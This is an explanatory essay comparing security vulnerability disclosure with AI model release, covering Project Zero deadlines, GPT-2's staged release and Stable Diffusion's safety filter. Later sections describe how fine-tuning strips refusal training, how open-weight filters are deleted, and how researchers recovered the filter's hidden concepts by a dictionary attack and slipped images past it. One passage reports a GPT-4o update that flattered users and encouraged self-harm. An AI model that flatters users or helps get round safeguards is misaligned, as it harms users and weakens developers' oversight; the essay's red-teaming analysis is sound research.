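# Responsible release of AI models and what it borrows from security disclosure

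## How security flaws are disclosed and how AI models are released

Responsible release is the practice of deciding who may use a new AI model, in what form, and after which checks. A model's weights are a very long list of numbers that store what it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and answer requests over the internet, which is called hosted access. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. A capable model can help people do harm as well as good. If a model proves faulty, its developer can withdraw it if it is hosted, but mostly can't take back weights that have been published.

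Computer security faced a related problem much earlier. Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software has information that is equally useful to the people who must fix it and to those who want to break in. Since the 1990s, researchers and software companies have debated how to handle such information and developed a set of customs called coordinated disclosure. Generally, the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and later tells the public, on an agreed timetable. People who write about AI releases now borrow freely from these customs, sometimes without saying which part of the analogy they mean.

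### One flaw, from report to repair

While studying Google's Pixel 10 phone late in 2025, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, found one in the driver for a video chip (the software that controls the chip for the operating system). The driver let programs without special rights write directly to the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. By combining this flaw with an older one in a Dolby audio decoder, Project Zero could take over the phone without any action by its owner, according to the May column of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

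*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes what should happen after someone finds such a flaw. CVD stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and the guide comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and companies deal with each other. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, whoever maintains the product. The vendor's engineers confirm the flaw and rank it against the others in their queue. They prepare and test a fix, then publish it with an advisory, and users install it. If the vendor does not answer, or if many vendors share the flaw, an outside coordinator can step in. CERT/CC adapted these phases from ISO/IEC 30111, the international standard on how vendors handle reports internally. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 29147, covers how vendors receive reports and publish advisories.

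Project Zero reported the Pixel flaws to the Android team in November 2025, and the Android team patched them 71 days later, in February 2026. Both teams are part of Google, but according to Project Zero's policy page (Google Project Zero, 2019; last revised July 2025), it reports flaws in Google's products through the same channel as any outsider.

The weeks between report and publication are the embargo, during which only the parties who need the technical details should have them. The advisory ends the embargo, at least in part, and lists which versions have the flaw and what users should do. It normally carries a number from a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that an advisory, a news story and a company's scanning tool can all refer to the same flaw. The Dolby flaw, for instance, is CVE-2025-54957, a year and a serial number. Approved organisations,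 many of them software vendors, assign the numbers.

Embargoes sometimes break. In November 2026, word leaked of a Java flaw, CVE-2026-114938, that the research firm Calif was holding back. Calif announced that it would publish early, Oracle and the OpenJDK project issued fixes the same afternoon, and Calif then published its write-up, according to the November column of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Calif still withheld its exploits, the working attack code, for particular applications. The existence of a flaw, its description and a finished exploit can each become public on a different day, and a leak of one does not necessarily force the release of the rest.

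### How long to wait

The routine doesn't specify how much time the vendor gets. Evans, Grosse and colleagues described two camps in *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010). Most researchers told the vendor privately, the vendor fixed the flaw at some later date, and the public learned the details then or afterwards. Supporters of full disclosure wanted researchers to give the details to everybody. They argued that users have a right to protect themselves and that embarrassed vendors work faster. CERT/CC's guide still includes the counterargument that a warning without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until a remedy exists.

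For over a decade, Google's researchers let vendors decide when flaws would be published. By the account of Project Zero, a Google security team, many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Waiting does no harm if only the finder and the vendor know of a flaw, but the team had growing evidence that attackers were finding many of the same ones. It therefore set a fixed deadline of 90 days, after which it would publish a flaw whether or not the vendor had fixed it. When Google (2015) extended the deadline to the rest of the company, it called 90 days a middle course; the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers, allowed 120.

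Vendors disliked the disclosure deadlines set by Google's Project Zero. In January 2015, Google published details of Microsoft flaws two days before Microsoft was due to patch them. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* reported that Chris Betz of Microsoft called the decision a "gotcha" at the expense of customers. The following month, Project Zero began giving vendors 14 extra days if a fix was almost ready.

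By July 2025, Project Zero had counted 2,131 flaws under the deadline, of which 95 had become public without a patch, a success rate of about 95.5%. This is decent evidence that vendors can meet a deadline when someone enforces it, but weaker evidence that users are safer overall. The count is Project Zero's own, and the team concedes that some vendors prioritized its reports over others that carried no deadline.

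Project Zero also defended publishing unfixed flaws on the grounds that each report typically covered only one of the chain of flaws an attacker would need, and that turning it into a practical attack took skill and money few attackers would spend. AI has weakened that argument. On 13 November 2026 the team announced a new policy, which Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) explains. Since 2021 vendors had been given up to 90 days to produce a fix, and users another 30 to install it, before details were published. The new policy removes the extra 30 days and the grace period, and the 90-day deadline falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team argues that language models make attackers more likely to find a flaw during the embargo, and shorten the time from patch to exploit so much that zero is now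 a reasonable estimate. The team also has more flaws to report, finding several a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

Anecdotes from outside Google support this. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. In another case, he used a language model to build an exploit from a published patch in half an hour. The article also describes a five-day embargo on a Linux flaw that ended within hours because other people had independently found and published the same kind of flaw.

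Anthropic, an AI developer whose models now find flaws in bulk, has shortened its deadlines too. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, serious flaws that the company reports from 1 January 2027 become public after 30 days and others after 45, or sooner if a patch appears. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Unlike Anthropic, Project Zero refuses to vary its deadline by severity. The team's reason, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, is that severity does not change how likely attackers are to find a flaw. That seems right, but severity does change what users lose if attackers find it.

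Maintainers may not be able to keep up. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that they will "burn out and give up". A deadline pushes vendors who could work faster but does very little when a vendor has no more time to give.

### Contacts, bounties and legal cover

Someone who finds a security flaw needs somewhere to report it. Most large vendors publish a security contact, an address or form that reaches people able to act on the report. Many also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports. Google's *Expanding Transparency* describes an exchange in which the company fixes what people report in a sensible time and asks them for reasonable notice before they go public. From December 2026, Google will also publish bounty reports that earned $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix.

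Legal safe harbour is a vendor's written promise not to sue researchers, or report them to the police, if they act in good faith and follow the vendor's rules. Researchers need this promise because testing someone else's system can look exactly like breaking into it. It binds only the vendor that makes it, so others could still sue or prosecute. The US Department of Justice reduced this risk in 2022 by telling its prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the country's main anti-hacking statute.

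Channels for reporting security flaws have a defined scope. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* directs reports of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its training should prevent, to a different address from reports of software vulnerabilities. A flaw in the model's behaviour is a different kind of case from a flaw in the website, and different people fix it.

### What may stay secret

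Disclosure customs deal with faults, but there is an older question about whether a system's ordinary design should be secret. The standard answer comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote on military ciphers in 1883. Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is known. A design that thousands of people use will leak sooner or later, and replacing it is slow and expensive, whereas a key is short and easy to change.

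AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic, follows the rule because its security rests on the key alone. The US standards institute chose it in 2000 after an open contest in which cryptographers spent years attacking one another's published designs. The makers of the DVD scrambling system relied instead on keeping the method secret, and in 1999 programmers worked it out and released software that undid the scrambling.

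The principle is a rule for designers and does not oblige anyone to publish everything at once. It is compatible with an embargo, which hides a particular fault for a few weeks while a repair is on the way. It rules out protection that lasts only as long as nobody looks inside. Project Zero similarly regards a fix in public source code as roughly equal to disclosure, because attackers read the code and work backwards to the flaw.

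Security by design starts earlier, when the system is built, and aims to make whole classes of flaw impossible rather than fix them one at a time. Java, for example, checks every write to a list of values against the list's length. An ordinary Java program therefore cannot spill data into neighbouring memory, a mistake behind a great many attacks on programs in older languages. The flaw that Calif found was in code that these checks did not cover. Java had replaced one common operation with hand-tuned machine code for speed, and on malformed input that code wrote 64 bytes where at most two belonged.

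### Levels of access to a model

The debate over disclosing software flaws is about information, while the debate over releasing AI models is largely about access, which comes in degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. One of the six, staged release, is a way of moving along this scale. The developer widens access in steps and uses the time between them to study misuse and prepare, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it published progressively larger versions of its language model GPT-2. The table lists the other five levels, with a separate row for hosted fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, and several developers sell it as a service.

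| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can monitor | What the developer can patch | What the developer can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing, or a product built on the model | All use | Everything | Everything |
| Hosted access through a website or app | Answers to their requests | Requests, answers and accounts | The model and its filters, for all users at once | Any account, or the whole service |
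| Hosted access through a programming interface (API) | The same, from their own software | The same, by customer | The same, plus limits on how fast a customer may send requests | Any customer's access |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A version trained on their data, still on the developer's servers | The training data as well as later requests | The original and the altered version | The altered version too |
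| Downloadable weights | The model itself | Almost nothing | New versions only; old copies stay as they are | Nothing that people have already copied |
| Fully open | Weights, code and training data | Almost nothing | New versions only | Nothing, and others can rebuild the model |

Developers have incomplete control at the hosted levels. Users share passwords, and a determined attacker can get harmful output from a model through ordinary requests. Hosted fine-tuning is the hardest of these levels to control, because a customer can disguise harmful training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists reliable detection of such data as an unsolved problem. A developer who discovers the disguised data can still delete the altered model.

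A developer can also give downloadable weights only to approved applicants. Solaiman considers this a real but unreliable barrier, since any recipient can pass the file on. Even when anyone may download the weights, the largest models need expensive hardware to run, which excludes casual users but not organisations that can afford it.

The large gap in the table is between hosted fine-tuning and downloadable weights. Casper and colleagues illustrate it with two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading over three million times a month. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have issued a corrected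 version and asked people to switch, but it could not have replaced the copies they had already downloaded.

### Refusals and filters

Developers restrain a model in two main ways, which differ in how well they hold up once the weights are public. One is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals until it declines such requests on its own. This changes the weights, so anyone who copies them also gets the refusal behavior, but fine-tuning can undo it. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers have consistently reversed the best current training methods within dozens of steps of further training. Methods designed to resist such tampering have withstood several hundred steps at most when other teams tested them. Even thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

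A safety filter, also called a classifier, is a component separate from the model. On a hosted service, a filter checks each request for forbidden content. If the request passes, the model writes an answer, and a second filter may check that answer before the user sees it. The user cannot bypass either check because both run on the developer's server.

Someone who downloads the weights gets only the middle step, because the filters aren't in that file. A developer can publish a filter beside the weights, as the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion did in 2022. But the filter then runs on the user's machine, and the user can delete the lines of code that call it, which Casper and colleagues describe as trivial. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) conclude more generally that safety measures are better understood as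 part of the whole system than as part of the model.

Filters can still be useful with open weights. A hospital or bank that runs an open-weight model can put a filter between the model and its staff and customers. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend this, along with access limits and human oversight, in a joint paper summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. The filter protects against people who send requests to the machine, but not against the machine's owner.

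### The flaw, the vendor, the fix and the deadline

Open-source software has the same recall problem, and coordinated disclosure helps manage it. Dries Buytaert, who founded the web publishing system Drupal, makes the comparison in *Responsibility follows control*. Anyone may copy Drupal's code. When someone privately reports a flaw, Drupal's security team prepares a fix in confidence, then publishes an advisory and urges site owners to upgrade. The team cannot change the copies already running. Site owners have a strong incentive to install the fix because an attack would harm them, but someone who has downloaded a model to misuse it has every reason to keep the old version.

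That difference makes security disclosure practices harder to apply to AI models than the shared vocabulary suggests. The "flaw" in a model might be a jailbreak, which the developer of a hosted model can address with a better filter. It might also be a skill, such as finding holes in other people's software, that works exactly as the developer intended. In that case the maintainers of the other software have to make the fixes, and the AI developer's role is closer to the finder's than the vendor's. Deadlines also work differently. Project Zero sets a date for someone else's product and publishes if the vendor misses it, whereas an AI developer usually picks its own release date and can move it. Applying disclosure practices to a given release therefore requires identifying the flaw, the vendor, what would count as a fix, and who sets the deadline.

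## GPT-2 in 2019: a language model released in growing sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that writes by predicting one word after another, trained on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the full model and publish a much smaller one, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure is an older name for coordinated disclosure, so OpenAI was knowingly borrowing from computer security.

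OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 produced a reasonable passage about half the time on subjects common on the web, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI worried mainly about the volume of harmful text that people could produce with such a model. They could write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse or fakes, and write spam, all more cheaply than before.

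### Four releases in nine months

A model's size is its number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and published the smallest first.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published or shared |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes; the two largest models, for selected partners only |
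| 20 August | 774 million | A technical report and a template contract for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

(Older articles give the two smaller models 117 million and 345 million parameters. OpenAI had miscounted and later corrected the figures.)

In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, not to release anything further. It admitted that it was not sure the decision was right and that other researchers could rebuild the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to talk about the consequences.

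When OpenAI released the second model in May, it introduced the term "staged release" for the gradual release of a family of models. It also argued that many groups could already train something as capable as this 355-million-parameter model, so publishing it would add little danger. Writers on AI policy now call this an argument from marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

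### What the delay produced

By August, four research groups had access to the unreleased full model. Cornell University studied how easily readers fall for generated text. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at what extremists could do with the model, and the University of Oregon studied its biases. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether generated text can still be detected after someone fine-tunes the model on a particular subject.

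Sarah Kreps at Cornell and her co-author Miles McCain asked people whether news articles were credible. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the samples to imitate a disinformation team, so the result applies to GPT-2 with a human editor. OpenAI said findings like this made it more cautious.

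In a later Cornell survey, readers rated the credibility of text from three of the models out of ten. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI concluded that the last step up was small and counted this in favour of release. That's fair, but the size of the step depends on what OpenAI had already published. The full model gains 0.19 over the 774-million model but 0.84 over the 355-million model, more than four times as much. If a developer releases models in small enough steps, each will add little to the one before.

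The Middlebury group fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda promoting white supremacy, Marxism, jihadism and anarchism. This showed that extremists could do the same, but not that any had done so.

Detection, the closest thing to a defence, went less well. In August OpenAI put the accuracy of existing methods in the low to mid 90s percent, and estimated that a working system would need 99.9% or more. The gap matters because most text is genuine. If people write a million posts a day on a website, a detector that misjudges 5% of them will wrongly flag 50,000, while one that misjudges 0.1% will flag 1,000. The detector OpenAI published in November caught about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI considered this too low for anyone to rely on alone, and noted that forgers could use the detector to practise evading it.

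In November OpenAI also reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. I would not rely much on this finding. OpenAI had published the weights, so it had no record of what people did with them, and for most of the nine months the public had only the smaller models. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Still, seven years later The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reported that the feared harms never appeared, probably in part because people already had alternatives.

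OpenAI also wanted to influence other developers, and it had some success. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds language models, decided against releasing its own large version. AI21 Labs, a start-up, published only a small variant of its text generator. OpenAI said in August that findings from a partner, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model, might change its plans for the full model, but it did not say how serious the findings or misuse would have to be.

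### The students who rebuilt it

By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. One replicator was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, who described his work that June in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He spent about 200 hours and between 600 and 800 euros on it, and used a great deal of free computing time from Google. He planned to publish the full-size model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but he changed his mind and withheld it.

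Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, went ahead and published their version in August, according to Wikipedia's *GPT-2*, so anyone could download a 1.5-billion-parameter model well before OpenAI released its own. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues explain that neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the published code of Grover, another text generator, and collected their training pages through Reddit links, as OpenAI had. On most test sets, their model predicted text about as well as the original. Google again supplied the computing time, which they valued at about $50,000.

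These projects show that students could acquire the knowledge. They are weaker evidence that any spammer could have paid for the machines, although Gokaslan and colleagues point out that slower training costs much less. The price has since fallen, and by May 2024 a programmer could retrain the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20, as Willison (2024) noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*.

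Critics took the replications as proof that withholding the model had done little good. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, since large language models were the best tools for spotting generated text. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at NVIDIA, thought the staged release had not been very useful because the work was so easy to repeat, though it might set a precedent. Others were more favourable. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* rejected the comparison with Photoshop, which critics often cited as a feared technology that did little harm. It argued that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

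In an interview for *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), Gokaslan also contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with security practice, where software flaws are often published after only about a month. A month was on the short side even then, since Google's Project Zero allowed vendors 90 days. A larger problem with the comparison is that software vendors use the delay to write a patch. Nobody was preparing a patch for GPT-2, so there was no obvious point at which to stop waiting. The comparison could therefore suggest that even a month would have been pointless, just as easily as that nine months was too long.

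Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study how to defend against it. They first gave the largest version to researchers who asked by email, and several months later to everyone. They too used security arguments, saying that attackers could easily build their own model, that defenders needed to know the attack, and that security through obscurity does not work.

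The objection to security through obscurity seems misplaced here. Kerckhoffs's principle warns designers against protecting a system by hiding how it works. OpenAI was hiding a tool that people might use against other systems, such as newspapers, shops and forums. Publishing the tool's design would have made these targets safer only if someone could use that knowledge to build a defence.

### Who gains when the knowledge is public

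Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, took up this last question. They noticed that OpenAI and its critics were both reasoning in terms from computer security, and asked whether that field's conclusions applied to AI. They compare how much publishing a piece of research helps people who want to do harm with how much it helps people trying to prevent it, and call this the offence-defence balance of the knowledge. They leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so a bad balance is not by itself enough reason to withhold research.

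Comparing GPT-2 with the flaw that Project Zero found in the Pixel 10's video driver makes the argument easier to follow.

**Would attackers get the knowledge anyway?** Publication does little harm if attackers would discover the knowledge themselves or hear of it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe think this is likely for software flaws, which keep appearing and are usually easier to find than a scientific result. Someone else might well have found the Pixel flaw. A government running a disinformation campaign could perhaps have hired people to build a model similar to GPT-2. But many other wrongdoers have less talent and computing power, and Shevlane and Dafoe object to judging the whole group by its most capable members.

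Researchers sometimes argue that publishing does little harm because another group will soon publish the same work. Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should disregard this and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. I find this only half convincing. It is a good rule if most of the field will follow it, and several groups did hold back in 2019. But once a single team published a full-size model, OpenAI's restraint protected very little.

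Defenders might also get the knowledge without publication, in which case publishing it does less good. The Android team needed Project Zero's report because a phone has many places where a flaw could be, and the report pointed to one. The main misuse of a text generator, however, is obvious without a demonstration. The companies that would have to deal with it, such as Facebook, employ many AI researchers and were among the most likely to work out the technique themselves.

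**Who can absorb and apply it?** Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a result but could not have produced it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". Its limits depend on what is published. A finished exploit for the Pixel flaw helps more attackers than a description does, because they don't have to write the exploit themselves. (Language models have since made exploits easier to write, so a description now helps more attackers than it used to.) In AI, a paper mostly helps strong research groups, code helps weaker ones, and weights help those who cannot afford to train the model. OpenAI published its paper in February and the full weights in November, so its delay mainly affected people without the money or skill to rebuild the model, which is a reasonable group to target if the worry is spam.

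The Android team could patch the Pixel flaw. A software patch typically removes a flaw completely, and publication helps because it tells the people who write patches what to repair. A text generator exploits people's habit of taking fluent writing as a sign that a person wrote it, and no one can patch that habit. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's useful ability to recognise one another by voice, which can't be patched either.

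A detector might work instead, and publishing a generator does help people build one. But Grover's developers found that when they discarded the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many such articles. An attacker with a copy of the detector can filter articles the same way. Even a detector that works may be impractical. To catch the caller imitating the executive, a telephone company would have to listen in on calls, and it would sometimes flag real people.

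Software fixes are easier to spread than the remedy often proposed for generated text, which was to warn society. Phones download updates over the internet, and a website's owner can repair it for every visitor at once. A warning relies on each reader to be more suspicious, and suspicious readers will also distrust some of what is true.

Disclosed flaws can be hard to fix in fields other than AI, too. In 2003 a security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system by hand in every building that had one. Fixes were easy in his field but not in theirs, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

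Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. I think their reasoning about fixes is sound and matters most, because the speed of a warning makes little difference if nobody can act on it. But their analysis gives only the direction of the effect, not its size. Little turned out to be at stake with GPT-2, so the case is poor evidence for either side about what to do with a more dangerous model. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, had second thoughts in 2024. In a passage Willison quotes, he warned against using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present.

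### From smaller models to fewer users

Few developers copied OpenAI in releasing one size after another. According to The Decoder, the industry settled on testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it. OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, as a hosted service. "Staged release" now usually means giving a few people access to a model first and more people later. The early users may be employees, invited testers or vetted customers, and the developer may hold back some features, such as fine-tuning, until it has seen how they behave. For example, in 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview first to organisations that defend software.

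A developer learns different things from releasing a model in growing sizes than from widening access by user. Most people who tried GPT-2 before November were using a weaker model than the one OpenAI was deciding whether to release, so OpenAI had to guess how much more harmful the full model might be. When access widens by user, the first group has the full model. If the model is hosted, the developer can also fix problems before the next group joins, which OpenAI could not do once people had downloaded GPT-2. Even a developer who plans to publish the weights can begin with a small hosted trial.

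## Stable Diffusion in 2022: a public safety filter with hidden contents

Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions, had a hosted trial of this kind before its developers published the weights in August 2022. Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work, and a start-up called Stability AI trained and released the model. Stable Diffusion could run on a home computer with a good graphics card, whereas OpenAI kept its image generator, DALL·E 2, on its own servers.

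The developers put a safety filter in the software package. They published the filter's code but hid the list of things it looked for. Within weeks, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, had recovered nearly all of it. (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points.)

### Twelve days from researchers to the public

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reports that more than 10,000 people took part in the trial and made 1.7 million images a day. The company then began giving the weights to researchers. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reports that just over a thousand got access and that the model lacked DALL·E 2's filters.

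| Date in August 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 | Stability AI announces access to the weights for researchers |
| 17 | Users of the message board 4chan reportedly have a leaked copy |
| 19 | The developers add the safety filter to the code |
| 22 | Stability AI publishes the weights for everyone, with the filter on by default |

AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* gives the date of the leak. If that date is right, the leaked copy was older than the filter. Mind Matters (2022) quotes a TechCrunch report that several 4chan threads were devoted to fake nude pictures of celebrities and other pornography made with the model. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, called the leak "unfortunate". It is unclear who was responsible for it.

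The research stage did little to test the filter. Rando and colleagues point out that the developers added it three days before the public release, so researchers had the model without a filter for nine of the twelve days. The change log of CompVis, the Munich group that shares the model's files, dates the upload of the filter's weights to 20 August, later still. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* credits the beta tests with helping to make the release safe. The tests may have helped in other ways, but three days left little time to find out what the filter missed.

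### How the filter decides

The filter runs after the model has finished an image and before the user sees it. It relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns an image or a piece of text into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. OpenAI trained CLIP on images and their captions so that an image and a fitting caption get vectors that point in similar directions. The vector for a word can therefore stand in for pictures of the thing the word describes.

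The developers chose 17 words and short phrases for content they wanted to block, ran each through CLIP, and stored the resulting vectors. For every new image, the filter does the following:

1. It uses CLIP to turn the image into a vector.
2. It measures how closely this vector lines up with each of the 17 stored vectors.
3. It compares each result with a threshold for that concept, which the developers set by hand.
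4. If any result is above its threshold, it replaces the image with a black square.

The measure in step 2 is cosine similarity. For an image vector v and a concept vector c, it is

cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (|v| × |c|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the product of their lengths leaves only their direction to affect the result. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The filter's real thresholds lie between 0.18 and 0.22.

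This invented example uses four numbers per vector instead of 768. The image is v = (1, 1, 1, 1) and the concept is c = (9, −3, −3, 1). The products add up to 9 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 4. The lengths are 2 and 10, so the similarity is 4 / (2 × 10) = 0.20. If the threshold for this concept is 0.205, the image passes.

The filter also stores three "special care" vectors. An image that matches one of them isn't blocked for that reason alone, but the filter then becomes stricter about the other 17 concepts. In the code that Boykis (2022), in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, reproduces, an adjustment starts at 0 and rises to 0.01 after a special-care match. The filter blocks an image if, for at least one of the 17 concepts,

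cos(v, c) + adjustment > threshold

In the invented example, a special-care match would raise 0.20 to 0.21. That is above 0.205, so the filter would now block the image. An adjustment of 0.01 sounds tiny, but the 17 real thresholds span a range of only 0.04. (The summary of the code in Rando and colleagues' appendix has the two values of the adjustment the wrong way round. Their main text describes the rule correctly.)

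### Words stored as numbers

Anyone could work out all of this, including the thresholds, by reading the code, a copy of which is in Hugging Face's *safety checker*. The code reserves places for 17 concept vectors and three special-care vectors, and the software loads their numbers separately. The developers left out only the words that the vectors represent. Nobody can tell by looking at a vector's 768 decimals whether they stand for nudity, a massacre or the name of a politician.

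The developers wrote on the model's page that the concepts were "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter", a passage still found in DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert proposed describing the filter on that page, and a user in the discussion asked for at least broad hints about what it detected besides nudity.

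Hiding the words this way doesn't work well because anyone can check a guess. CLIP was public, so a person could run a likely word through it and look for an exact match among the stored vectors. Passwords have the same weakness. A careful website stores only a scrambled form of each password, called a hash. Someone who steals the file can't unscramble the hashes, but can scramble a long list of common passwords and look for matches. This is called a dictionary attack, and it succeeds whenever the secret is something people would think of.

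A filter like this one has to use words that people can guess. A 128-bit cipher key can be a random number with about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, but the developers couldn't use random strings because CLIP would not connect them with the images they wanted to block. They needed ordinary words for sexual content, and there aren't many of those. CLIP also gives related words similar vectors, so a guesser can tell when a wrong guess is close, which a proper hash would prevent. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even if everything except its key is public. The list was part of the design, and it was too easy to guess to serve well as a key.

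Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came very close on the other two. Running their word lists through CLIP took about a minute on a graphics processor that anyone can rent for less than a dollar. After releasing the paper, they learned that the words were also in plain text in a repository belonging to LAION, the group behind the training images. Nothing there connected the list to Stable Diffusion's filter, and the developers hadn't mentioned it when someone asked them directly about the hidden concepts. But the list let Rando and colleagues confirm their guesses.

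### What was on the list

All 17 concepts were sexual, so none covered violence or gore, and the three special-care concepts all referred to children. In Rando and colleagues' tests, the filter did not stop violent images, even of children, because the special-care rule only makes it stricter about sexual content. The filter also did not restrict realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI prohibited at the time. Some sexual images got through as well.

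The filter also blocked pictures it should have allowed. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts, although the images were not explicit. When they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. CLIP had apparently learned to place pictures of Trump near the term "nsfw" (not safe for work), one of the 17 concepts. One prompt with a small sample is too little to estimate the overall error rate, but nobody would predict this kind of error from reading the list of concepts, because the fault lies in CLIP's associations.

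Others also ran into false alarms. Boykis got a black square when she asked for a picture of dolphins to illustrate a blog post. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) used other tools to identify inappropriate images, citing the filter's high false positive rate.

A developer building a children's drawing app on Stable Diffusion needed to know that the filter ignored violence. Otherwise, the developer might reasonably have assumed that a "safety" filter covered it. At least one textbook made this mistake. Packt's *Turning off the model safety checker* tells readers that the filter checks for "NSFW, violent, or unsafe content". Readers who trusted that description would have had no reason to add a second filter.

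### Why the developers hid the words

Rando and colleagues shared their findings with the Stable Diffusion team and the people who had built the model into Hugging Face's software. Both groups acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect. They said they had obscured the words to reduce users' exposure to explicit content, a different reason from the one on the model's page.

Rando and colleagues call this a valid point but think the drawbacks of secrecy outweigh it. That seems clearly right, because the filter's developers could have protected readers without hiding anything important. They could have said, without explicit language, that the filter blocks sexual images and ignores violence, which is most of what app developers needed to know. They could have put the full list in a separate file behind a warning, much as Rando and colleagues put their own disturbing examples behind links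 with a notice.

Keeping the list of concepts secret gave little protection, because Rando and colleagues could get sexual images past the filter by a method that did not require knowing the concepts. The developers presumably feared that people who knew the list would find the filter easier to bypass, which could be true of some filters. The secrecy also delayed honest users, who had to wait for someone to work out what was on the list.

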